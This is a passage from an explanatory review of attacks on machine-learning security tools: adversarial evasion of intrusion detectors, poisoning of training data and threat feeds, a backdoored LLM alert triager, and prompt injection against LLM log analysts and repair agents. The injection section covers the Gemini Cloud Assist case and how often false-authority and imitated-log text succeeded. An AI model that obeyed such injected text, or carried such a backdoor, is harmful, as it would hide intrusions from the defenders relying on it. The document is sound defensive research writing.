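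Both rates are difficult to interpret because of how the researchers labelled their data. They called a sequence of packets an attack if it contained at least three DNS packets larger than 100 bytes within 30 seconds. The network had therefore learned to reproduce a fairly simple rule, and packet length was one of its input features. If an alteration brought the packets below 100 bytes, "harmless" would be the correct answer under that rule. Mathews and colleagues acknowledge that neither algorithm necessarily produces realistic packets. Mathews also told The Daily Swig, in *Adversarial attacks can cause DNS amplification, fool network defense systems*, that they had not yet tried commercial products.

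Attacks succeed less often when researchers add constraints. Elizalde and colleagues studied encrypted DNS traffic from two sources. One is malware that generates random-looking domain names and looks them up until it finds one its operator has registered. The other is programs that use DNS as a tunnel, hiding other data inside the queries. The researchers trained a second neural network on real connections to learn which features normally occur together, and used it to keep the altered samples more realistic. For samples altered with projected gradient descent, this constraint cut the share that passed as harmless encrypted DNS from 92.3% to 52.5%, and the share that passed as web traffic from 99.9% to 20.7%.

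Even then, the altered samples broke between three and four of the feasibility rules on average, down from about five, and none satisfied all of them. Most often, the packet counts didn't add up to 16. The researchers conclude that constrained attacks remain effective, but by their own definition of a feasible sample, the success rate was zero. They leave converting the samples into actual packets for future work.

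In *DoH Deception*, Valente, Osti and colleagues rebuilt four common types of detector for tunnels in encrypted DNS and attacked them using only the detectors' outputs. With no constraints on the changes, every altered sample passed as harmless, but some had impossible values such as negative times. In the next version of the attack, they kept each feature within the range that real tunnel programs produce. In the strictest version, they also limited changes to 12 timing features, because a tunnel's user can delay packets fairly easily.

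The strictest attack worked for five of the six tunnel programs. One of the four detectors resisted it completely, although the abstract says the methods evaded all four. That detector was also the least accurate on unaltered traffic, at 91.92% compared with more than 99.6% for the others, so high accuracy on an ordinary test did not predict which detector would resist the attack. Valente and colleagues used a lenient standard for success, requiring only one working example per tunnel program. But they also reproduced the altered timing with a real program, by sending its traffic through another program that adjusted the delays.

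Zou and colleagues, one of whom works at NIST, ran the most demanding test. They counted an altered packet as a success only if it compromised the target machine and the detector labelled the captured packet harmless. The first attack was ARP poisoning, in which an attacker on a local network falsely claims another machine's address to receive its traffic. The detector reads 42 bytes of each packet and normally catches 99.59% of these attacks.

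Zou and colleagues tried 17 general methods, which together produced 588 altered samples that fooled the detector, but none of the samples worked as an attack. The researchers examined the output of the image-recognition algorithm that the Citadel study also used and found that most of the packets were no longer ARP packets, because the algorithm had overwritten the field that identifies them.

The researchers then marked which bytes an attacker could change without making the packet invalid and restricted the search to those. Starting from 100 packets, a search guided by the detector's scores found 36 altered packets that fooled it, and 23 of these also succeeded against the target. The other 13 failed because the search had given them an address that no machine on the network could use. The paper reports a success rate of 63.8%, which is 23 out of 36, but the rate is 23% when measured against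 the original 100 packets.

DNS cache poisoning was much harder to hide. In this attack, a forged answer makes a resolver store a false address for a domain name. The detector examines six consecutive packets at a time, and the attacker usually controls only one of them. The search succeeded in none of the 100 samples with one attacker packet, and in at most five of the 89 samples with two.

Sending extra packets every tenth of a second lowered the detection rate for these six-packet samples from 99.39% to 55.24%. But a single alarm exposes the whole session, and only two of 33,177 attack sessions raised no alarm. Zou and colleagues recorded those two and simulated an attacker who waited for the same sequence of packets to occur again. After about four days and 46,545 DNS sessions, the attack succeeded without an alarm.

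That attacker had started and abandoned three earlier attempts, and the detector caught all three. A defender who investigated any of them might have found the intruder before the successful attempt. The researchers also gave their attacker full access to the detector and delayed the genuine DNS answers so that the forged ones arrived first. The study shows that evasion with working packets is possible, but it involves difficulties that the higher success rates in other studies don't reflect.

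### Defences, and attackers who know about them

A defence may stop existing attacks and still fail against a later one designed to defeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. Some of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but left in place the errors it would have led to. The researchers circumvented seven of the nine with techniques that worked around the useless gradients.

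The most direct defence is to train the detector on altered attacks labelled as hostile. Ioannou and colleagues tested this in 2026 against programs that learn to evade detection by trial and error. The attacking program could make up to ten successive changes and received the detector's score after each one. Detectors without the extra training ended up catching none of the hostile traffic. Their F1 score, which combines the share of hostile events caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was therefore 0. Their overall accuracy stayed high because most of the traffic was harmless. If one event in a thousand is hostile, a detector that misses every attack is still 99.9% accurate.

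After retraining, the best detector reached an F1 score of 1.0000. In Ioannou and colleagues' system, a retrained detector replaces the old one only if it passes a test on ordinary traffic and a reserved set of altered attacks. This is a sensible check against forgetting, but it mainly measures whether the detector recognises attacks like those it was trained on. An attacker who knows about the retraining would search for new alterations that evade the new detector. Ioannou and colleagues caution that the results don't prove the system is ready for arbitrary company networks.

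They also tested a separate model that looks for signs of alteration before an event reaches the main detector. The best version caught 96.9% of altered inputs on average. The attacking program had some information about this defence, because it lost a point whenever the separate model flagged a change. However, it gained five points for getting past the main detector, so an evasion that the separate model caught still earned most of the reward. An attacker who needs to get past both might try harder to do so. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 32 tries on average to get one past the separate model, although the earlier failures would give the defender plenty of warning.

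Defenders can also make the attacker's feedback unreliable. A method that Ennaji and colleagues proposed in December 2025 monitors for signs of probing and slightly changes the traffic features the attacker seems to be exploiting, so that each trial misleads the attacker. They report that it disrupts silent probing, searches along the detector's boundary and transfer attacks without reducing the detector's accuracy.

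Those are general types of attack, and an attacker who knew about this defence might adapt. If the changes were random and averaged out to zero, for example, the attacker could repeat each query and average the results. They would have to send each query a hundred times to cut the random error to a tenth. The defence also has no effect on an attacker who trains a substitute model on public data and never queries the real one.

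Defences such as Blacklight recognise a series of similar queries and reject them, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that these defences don't yet protect a model against attackers who can only query it. They may still slow down a careless attacker.

### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research on fooling models has moved away from what attackers do. According to a summary of their work in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), researchers from universities and industry could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network detectors, arguing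 that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical threat.

The RAND report reaches a similar conclusion for the military. Zhang and colleagues judge that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk than academic papers imply, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. Their reasoning only partly applies to network security. Someone hiding a vehicle from a drone has to paint or cover it and hope the camera records the right pattern, whereas a network attacker writes packets that the detector reads directly. The report also leaves out decoys that cause false alarms.

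The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. A successful evasion raises no alarm, so the defender may never examine it. Even if investigators find altered malware later, they usually can't tell from the file whether its author calculated a gradient, used trial and error or guessed.

Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who instead tries random changes and keeps the best one each time. The paper notes that gradients are good at locating the bytes that matter, so this attacker would probably need more attempts. The evidence is mixed on blind changes, which are made without consulting the detector at all. TextAttack fooled the Citadel detector every time this way, but random changes to the permitted bytes failed in both of Zou and colleagues' attacks. Blind changes seem to work mainly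 when the detector is fragile or the experiment permits unrealistic packets.

Attacks have also worked less well on real services than in earlier experiments. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested them on image classifiers that cloud companies offer to the public. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and the paper attributes their better results to common mistakes in the experiments.

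The best-documented evasion of a commercial product, however, was simple to carry out once discovered. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify program files. Skylight's researchers studied the product and found that its model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers evaded detection by adding pieces of text from the game to the end of malicious files.

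In the toy detector, this would be like adding a third feature with a negative weight, which the attacker can increase without changing the rest of the attack. The malware still ran because the program ignored the added text. According to Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database, the method worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Cylance also objected to Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". Even the lower rate would be serious for an antivirus product, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that an attacker would need little effort.

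Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing without first informing Cylance. Cylance released a patch three days later. Skylight's demonstration doesn't show that criminals used the method, but it does undermine the argument that outsiders can't study a commercial detector. Finding the weakness took skill, but one expert could have supplied many unskilled attackers, because copying the text into another file was easy.

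Cylance added controls against this kind of tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough freedom to evade the model, and advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Mathews likewise recommended pairing a neural network with a rule-based detector. An attacker then has to find a file that gets past both detectors. Adding text to the end of a file may lower a learned model's score, but signatures will still match the malicious code unless they are fingerprints of the entire file.

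## Corrupting the data from which the system learns

Some attackers poison a system's training data to hide a future attack, for example by teaching the system that a flood of traffic is normal. Others do it to make the system reject legitimate activity, such as a competitor's mail or a harmless website.

### Who can add to the data

When an organisation retrains its detector on recent traffic, anyone who can send traffic to the network can add to the training data, but an attacker also needs the system to store that traffic with a label that helps the attack. The effect lasts as long as the samples stay in the training data. If an office retrains every week on the last 90 days of traffic, one sample can influence 12 or 13 successive models.

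A moving baseline is a simpler form of learning, in which the system keeps a running average of normal activity and updates it every hour or day. The same people can influence it, but the effect fades as new data replaces old data.

Shared threat lists contain addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations consider hostile. Anyone whose reports a list accepts can influence it, and a wrong entry lasts until the list's operator removes it and every subscriber updates its copy. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a system that combines five lists. When an entry disappears from a list, the system marks it inactive so that other software can tell it is out of date. But if a list repeats an entry with a different risk score, the system keeps the higher score, so an exaggerated score remains even after the list's operator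 lowers it.

Supervised classifiers also need labels, which come from analysts, other security products or collections of known malware. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that public repositories and honeypots often supply malware for training. An attacker can therefore contribute samples without breaking into the training database. A wrong label can last for years if other organisations copy the collection that contains it.

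### A baseline that moves a little each day

Suppose a company runs a DNS server that answers queries about its own domain names. The server normally receives 100,000 queries a minute and fails at 300,000. A detector starts filtering when the volume is more than 30% above its baseline. Each night it moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards that day's volume:

$$B_{t+1} = 0.9B_t + 0.1v_t,$$

where $B_t$ is the baseline on day $t$ and $v_t$ is the volume. The attacker adds enough queries each day to bring the total to 25% above the baseline. This never triggers the filter, but the baseline grows by $0.1 \times 25\% = 2.5\%$ a day.

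| Day | Baseline (queries a minute) | Limit | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 128,000 | 166,400 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 163,900 | 213,000 | 204,800 |
| 30 | 209,800 | 272,700 | 262,200 |
| 34 | 231,500 | 301,000 | 300,000 |

On day 34 the attacker raises the volume to 300,000. The server fails, and the detector labels the traffic normal. On day 0 the same flood would have been more than twice the limit. If the attacker stopped just before the flood and traffic returned to 100,000, the baseline would still take 25 days to fall to within 10% of its old level.

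A detector that moved its baseline only 2% of the way each night would withstand the attack for 168 days, but it would also adapt more slowly to real changes. Suppose the company gains customers and its normal volume rises permanently to 150,000. Even if an analyst confirms that the traffic is harmless, so the detector learns from it, the faster detector raises false alarms for 4 days and the slower one for 19.

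The company could also require a person to approve any baseline more than 50% above the last approved one. In the example, the attacker would reach that point on day 17. The reviewer would still have to work out whether the growth came from customers.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested ways of poisoning a network anomaly detector so that it would miss later attacks. They developed a defence, but only for one type of detector.

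### Worm signatures and spam filters

Some early poisoning experiments targeted software that wrote signatures automatically. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, could spread faster than people could write signatures for them. A system called Polygraph collected suspicious traffic and looked for pieces the samples shared. Its designers reported that it worked even when 80% of the samples were unrelated noise.

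Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that 50% noise in the suspicious samples could be enough to mislead a signature generator if the attacker designed the noise. They rebuilt Polygraph from its published description and simulated a worm that sent a fake attack along with each real one. The fake only had to reach the collection of suspicious samples, without breaking into anything, and that is easy when a honeypot records everything it receives.

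Some of Polygraph's methods group similar samples before extracting a signature. Each fake shared more random bytes with its own worm than that worm shared with other worms, so the software tended to pair each worm with its fake and produce a signature that was useless against the next copy.

Another method scores each piece of text as $\ln(p_s/p_n)$, where $p_s$ is the share of suspicious samples that contain it and $p_n$ is the share of normal samples that do. It then adds up the scores. The researchers took text that browsers often send, such as "shockwave-flash", which they found in 11.9% of requests, and put overlapping nine-character pieces of it into the fakes.

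In a simplified version, each piece appears in half of the suspicious samples and 11.9% of normal ones, so it scores $\ln(0.5/0.119) \approx 1.44$. A normal request containing the full text has all seven pieces, so it scores about 10.0. The bytes that identify the worm appear in half of the suspicious samples and only 7 of 100,459 normal ones, but they score 8.9. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm would also block about one normal request in eight.

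*Paragraph*, published the same year by Polygraph's designers (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006), showed that an attacker can prevent such software from learning an accurate rule even if every training sample has the correct label. This result is more troubling because it means that checking labels is not always enough.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a related attack by Chung and Mok that gets legitimate traffic blocked. The attacker's machine first misbehaves so that a signature generator marks it as suspicious, then sends requests that resemble legitimate ones. The generator writes rules that block those requests, and the rules also block the legitimate requests they resemble.

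Nelson and colleagues applied a similar idea to SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker's messages would enter the training data correctly labelled as spam. SpamBayes starts by giving each word $w$ a raw score,

$$P(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)},$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a project's name appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the name, the score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages would only go from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore has most effect on the rare words that help the filter recognise legitimate mail.

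An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can send messages containing a whole dictionary. The researchers used 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, enough for many people to turn it off. But at 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together, so a defender who checked their length would probably notice them.

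The researchers also tried to block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets, though the researchers tested only 20. This attack is harder to notice because most other mail still arrives.

### Giving a malicious domain a good reputation

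A DNS reputation system scores domain names to identify those that attackers use, and networks can refuse to look up names with poor scores. *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems* (Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Georgia Tech, tested how an attacker can improve a malicious domain's score. In the study, the attacker owns the domain and can change its DNS records, pay for a longer registration, raise its popularity or wait. The attacker knows which features the system uses but can't change the model, and has limited time and money.

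These systems keep a history of the addresses each domain has pointed to, and of other domains that used the same addresses. In record stuffing, the attacker temporarily points the malicious domain at addresses of reputable websites. These false connections stay in the history after the attacker changes the records back. In response overloading, the attacker changes the DNS answer that the system is currently judging rather than the stored history. The answer lists reputable addresses alongside the malicious server's, and the malware tries each one until it reaches that server.

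The attacker can also corrupt a shared popularity list such as Tranco, which combines other rankings to make manipulation harder. With a $10-a-month VPN subscription, the researchers sent DNS queries for their own domain from thousands of different addresses. About 9,000 queries a day got the domain into Tranco's top million within 10 days and its top 500,000 within 14.

They trained a model with 43 features from earlier research and tested the changes on 200 malicious domains that it had classified correctly.

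| What the attacker changes | Passed as harmless | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds reputable addresses | 10% | $0 | under a day |
| Adds reputable addresses and registers for two years | 60% | $15 | under a day |
| Adds reputable addresses and reaches the top million | 92% | $10 | under 10 days |
| Reaches the top 500,000 | 100% | $10 | under two weeks |

The 100% result may partly reflect how the researchers chose their training data. Their harmless examples came either from the top 100,000 domains or from small businesses whose domains had never been in the top million. The model may therefore have learned to treat a high rank as near-proof that a domain was harmless.

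Galloway and colleagues also tested a well-known security vendor's system, which used rules written by experts instead of a learned model. Adding reputable addresses did not work, and a higher popularity rank worked only with another change, such as a longer registration. The attacker could also falsely list reputable nameservers, the servers that publish a domain's records. Combined with a longer registration, this worked in about a day and cost $15 per domain. The result shows that corrupt data can mislead expert-written rules as well as learned models. The reported 100% success rate comes from a small experiment, with results for only eight combinations of settings.

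An attacker can also damage a harmless domain's reputation by putting its name into malware and submitting the malware to a threat-intelligence service. Galloway and colleagues say that unpopular domains with short registrations are highly susceptible. In their introduction, they describe the attack as effective against the vendor, but they give no success rate. They also warn that many services collect data from the same sources. A system that counts how many lists contain an entry, such as the one in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, could treat one false report as several independent confirmations.

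The researchers recommend a separate fix for each attack that uses false nameservers. If the system gives credit only for current nameservers, old false records no longer help the attacker. If it also checks that every listed nameserver really answers for the domain, false entries in the current records stop working.

Removing popularity from the model stopped the popularity attacks completely, but the model's detection rate for malicious domains fell from 99.1% to 94.7%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.3% to 7.0%. If 0.8% of domains are malicious, as in the researchers' test, false positives per 100,000 domains would rise from about 1,300 to almost 7,000.

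The researchers did not explore whether the false records would also corrupt later retraining.

### Poisoned malware feeds and language models

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a detector that retrains on a feed of new program files. They inserted parts of harmless programs into malware, using methods designed to keep it working, and added the altered files to the training data with the label "harmless". The most damaging version changed only the import table, the list of outside functions a program uses. When these files made up 2.85% of the training data, the detector caught 86.0% of malware, down from 94.7%. More heavily altered files did less damage, even at 6.7% of the data.

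The model's ability to rank malware above harmless files barely changed, but the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 and the false-positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The researchers had set the detector to keep false positives low. Malware labeled "harmless" counts as a false positive when the detector gives it a high score, which probably pushed the threshold up. If so, a team could recover much of the lost detection by resetting the threshold using files it trusts.

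The same altered files did no noticeable harm when the researchers labelled them correctly. The attacks in *Paragraph* succeeded with correct labels because the attacker designed the samples to mislead the learning method, whereas Dolejš and colleagues designed theirs to look harmless. Their experiment used only 12,500 files and one round of poisoning, so it doesn't show what months of smaller contributions might do.

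An attacker can also poison a model before an organisation installs it. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that downloads a new version of the language model it uses to review alerts because the new version scores higher on a benchmark. Someone has trained that version to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

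To test this, they mixed 1,000 invented alerts with 100 malicious alerts about Alice that they had labelled harmless. They trained two small language models on 90% of the mixture. In a separate test, both models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice, yet their overall accuracy was 82.7%, up from 17–18% before training.

But the models may have stopped working for everyone else too. About 85% of the original alerts were harmless, so a model that dismissed every alert would also score above 80%. Before training, one model had scored 17.3% and labelled all of Alice's alerts malicious. Since 17.3% and 82.7% add up to 100%, that model may have called everything malicious, and the poisoned models may have called everything harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts about other users. They found that one model dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious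 alerts even after training on clean data, so the poisoning didn't cause all of its errors.

### Safeguards and their costs

A team can record where each sample came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. If a supplier proves unreliable, the team can remove all of that supplier's samples. Without such records, the team may not know what to remove. Apruzzese and colleagues make this objection to "machine unlearning", which cancels the effect of chosen samples without retraining the model. The record must identify the real sender, because a forged source address would mislead the team. Requiring reliable origins also means giving up useful data from anonymous contributors.

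Apruzzese and colleagues (2019) propose disguising stored data to protect it from an intruder who can write to the training database. The software might double each connection's duration and divide its byte count by 10 before storage, then reverse both changes before training. An intruder who doesn't know this might insert a connection with a duration of 2 and 240 bytes, but the model would learn from one with a duration of 1 and 2,400 bytes. The method doesn't protect against someone who sends traffic through the network, because the software disguises and restores that traffic correctly.

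Filters can reject suspicious samples before training, but they also reject good ones. Dolejš and colleagues used three models that examined different properties of each file. Together, the models rejected 95.6% of the most heavily altered files but kept only 84.5% of the clean data.

Nelson and colleagues instead measured what each message did to the filter. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared their errors on 50 other messages. This test identified every dictionary attack without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks aimed at one particular future message, because those had little effect on the mail in the test. They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds after an attack. The filter then labelled no legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure".

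Delayed learning gives people time to find bad data. Galloway and colleagues accepted a popular domain as a harmless training example only if it had been in the top 100,000 every day for 60 days. An attacker who kept a domain there for only two weeks could not have added it to those examples. But the model used current rankings to judge new domains, so the attacker could still benefit from a high ranking immediately.

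Waiting also delays learning about real attacks. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, so a detector that waited 30 days would always be about 17 million samples behind. One compromise is to use new reports immediately to raise alerts, but wait before training on them or letting them trigger automatic blocking.

A limit on each contributor stops one person from supplying most of the data. It works poorly if the system counts every internet address as a separate contributor, since a cheap VPN provides thousands of addresses. A percentage limit can also become too loose as the data grows. A limit of one per cent allows 100 samples in a set of 10,000, and 10,000 in a set of a million. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite research by Souly and colleagues finding that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays almost constant as the training data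 grows. But a strict limit may exclude a security company that really does discover most of the new malware.

Before deploying a new model, a team can test it on a fixed set of examples that outsiders can't change. In the baseline example, replaying the flood of 300,000 queries each week would reveal the problem on day 35. The test has to include the activity the attacker wants to hide, and an overall accuracy figure could easily miss an exemption for one user. Fixed tests also become outdated, and whoever supplies the new examples may be able to poison those too.

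If a test fails, the team can return to an earlier model, provided it has kept one from before the poisoning began. It also has to clean the data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. Further training on clean data may not be enough to fix a language model. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden behaviour survived safety training. Returning to an earlier model also discards what the system has correctly learned since. If the company in the baseline example restores the limit of 130,000 after its legitimate traffic has grown to 140,000, the detector will start filtering its customers' traffic.

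## Instructions hidden in the evidence a language model reads

An attacker can mislead a language-model analyst by writing text into the evidence it reads, without altering the model's training data. Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction.

Other log fields besides browser names and attempted user names can hold such text. A web server may record the address a visitor requested, and a company's DNS server may record every name it is asked to look up. A DNS name can be about 250 characters long, enough for a sentence or two. The attacker doesn't have to break in, or even send a request that succeeds, because failed requests are often what a security team most wants to record.

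The software that runs the analyst then puts these log entries into the same input as the organisation's instructions. A correctly written conventional program stores a user name in a field and never runs the contents as a command. A language model receives one long sequence of text and has to work out which parts are instructions from their wording and position, both of which an attacker can imitate.

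The security company Tenable made this attack work on a commercial product, Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to Google Cloud customers. Its researchers sent a web request to a test service and put their text in the field for the browser's name. When a user asked the assistant about the log entry, the summary included the researchers' phishing link. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the attacker needed no login, and asking why an app was failing for some users could also trigger the attack. The interface hid the injected text unless the user opened a panel of additional details.

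Google confirmed the problem in January 2025 and reported a fix in March, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. The assistant no longer shows clickable links in log summaries. This makes the phishing attack harder, but it wouldn't by itself stop the model from following instructions in a log. Tenable also thought an attacker could make the assistant search a customer's cloud for sensitive data, but it didn't demonstrate this.

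### How often it works on log entries

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text changes a model's judgement. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, to label log entries, summarise them or recommend responses to them. For each task they generated 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or smuggling data out through DNS. They added text to one attacker-controlled field in each of the 120 before giving the entries to the model.

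The researchers tried four types of text:

- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from an administrator
- an imitation of the log's structure, so that the entry seems to end early and a verdict seems to follow
- a command made to look like encoded data

They tested each type with no defence and with three defences. The first put every field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second also removed suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The third used the tags without the phrase filter, and limited the output to a few labels or prewritten sentences. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, except for the commands made to look encoded, which never worked.

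| Task | Defence | Direct command | False authority | Imitated structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | none | 0% | 68% | 17% |
| Label | marked fields | 0% | 15% | 17% |
| Label | marked fields, phrase filter | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| Label | marked fields, limited output | 0% | 33% | 16% |
| Summary | none | 7% | 49% | 96% |
| Summary | marked fields | 5% | 44% | 75% |
| Summary | marked fields, phrase filter | 15% | 35% | 27% |
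| Summary | marked fields, limited output | 0% | 24% | 38% |
| Response | none | 9% | 34% | 39% |
| Response | marked fields | 4% | 11% | 37% |
| Response | marked fields, phrase filter | 8% | 21% | 8% |
| Response | marked fields, limited output | 1% | 20% | 10% |

Direct commands, the best-known form of prompt injection, never got an attack labelled harmless. The experiment had no condition without injected text, but GPT-4o mini could evidently recognise the attacks, since it labelled none of them harmless when the injected text was a direct command. When it labelled 82 out of 120 attacks harmless after a false claim of authority, the claim was therefore almost certainly the cause.

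Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a simple program whose error rates came from earlier published research. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time when the model labelled undefended entries, but the real rate was 0%. It was more accurate for imitated structure in undefended summaries, where it predicted 95% and the real rate was 96%. Across all the labelling tests, its predictions were wrong by 30 percentage points on average. A team that relied on the simulation would prepare for the wrong attack, and a team that tested a real model only with direct commands would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

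Summaries are more vulnerable than labels because a model can fail without stating anything false. Labelling an entry requires a verdict, but summarising it also involves selecting which facts to include and how serious to make them sound. With imitated structure and no defence, the model never explicitly called an attack harmless, yet 96% of the summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one example, the model described an obvious attempt to attack a database as routine traffic. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

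Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with limited output. These averages include attacks that rarely work. An attacker who knew the best method for each task would succeed about 30% of the time against limited output and 26% against the phrase filter, which makes the phrase filter the better of the two on this measure. The margin of error for a single result is 7 to 9 points, so neither defence is clearly better. The study didn't test the two together.

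When the model had to label entries containing a false claim of authority, 33% of attacks succeeded against limited output, compared with 15% against marked fields alone. Limiting the output can't stop the claim from influencing the verdict, because the model has already read it. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has only two possible answers, false authority makes it choose the harmless one more often. But elsewhere they list three permitted labels, including "suspicious", so this explanation may be wrong.

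The results come from one small, older model and artificial logs. Real logging software may cut off long fields or change unusual characters, which could spoil an attack. The model also had no tools and read one entry at a time, so the experiment couldn't measure whether text in one entry might affect a model's judgement of the others when it reads a hundred together.

### Newer models and false explanations

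*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger models as malware analysts. Software extracted facts from each program, including any readable text and the system functions it uses, and the model judged the program from those facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs as malicious. The researchers then added text to each of those 35 files, falsely describing the program as part of a legitimate product and explaining its suspicious functions.

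Gemini labelled 30 of the 35 harmless when they contained the false description, but none when the researchers inserted direct commands instead. The false description is closer to an ordinary lie than to an instruction, so a model can follow its own instructions perfectly and still treat it as true.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a program harmless when it carried the false description, but GPT rated 25 of the 35 programs less serious than "malicious", and Claude rated 15 that way. These figures overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT had apparently rated at least nine of its 25 only "suspicious" in their original form. Claude often resisted by treating the description itself as a warning sign, since legitimate software seldom contains text defending it to an analyst. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three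 models, so the differences may reflect age as much as developer.

The false description also had to fit the program. It made less sense for 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which looked like software for taking over household devices. Gemini labelled 16 of them harmless, while GPT gave a less serious verdict than "malicious" to one and Claude did so for three.

Choi and colleagues did not run the altered programs to check that they still worked. They argue that the changes could not affect how a program runs, which is plausible because the computer never executes the added section. The changes also stopped Windows Defender from detecting 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had caught before, presumably by disturbing the patterns it looks for.

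### Analysts that can use tools

A language-model analyst with tools may read more attacker-written text than one without them, and it can do more damage if that text misleads it. For example, any search result that the analysts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* retrieve may contain something an outsider wrote.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked language-model agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. An outsider sends requests that cause errors, and the system logs each error with part of the request. That part contains a false explanation of the fault and recommends a repair that would weaken the system's security. The outsider can then cause enough errors to raise an alert, which starts the agent.

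The researchers tested the method on agents that used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They report that it got past two prompt injection filters, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's PromptGuard-2. A filter that looks for commands may miss a plausible but false error report. In the office example, a false log entry attributing slow connections to the DNS resolver might lead such an agent to block the resolver, without the attacker having to forge any packets.

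*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different protections prevent unsafe actions. Three small models each received 80 network-support tasks (240 trials in total). Every task included a ticket, alert, log or similar document that contained injected text. The model then chose one of six simulated tools. The main unsafe choice was to change a network device's settings without approval.

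| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Warning in the instructions | 25.6% |
| Warning repeated after the document | 21.7% |
| Document marked as untrusted | 18.3% |
| Second check by the same model, without the document | 10.0% |
| Tool for changing settings blocked completely | 5.0% |
| Separate program that checks for approval | 0% |

Direct commands and other obvious manipulation succeeded in 67.5% of undefended trials, although direct commands had always failed when GPT-4o mini labelled log entries. More plausible text, such as a false approval or a supposed emergency, succeeded in 97.5%. When the document was marked as untrusted, Llama took an unsafe action in 1.25% of trials, but Qwen did so in 48.75%. A warning that works with one model may do little with another, so a team has to repeat its tests when it changes models.

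The 10% that remained after the second check matters more than it may seem, because an attacker who wants to trigger an action needs only one success. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.10)^{10}\approx0.65.$$

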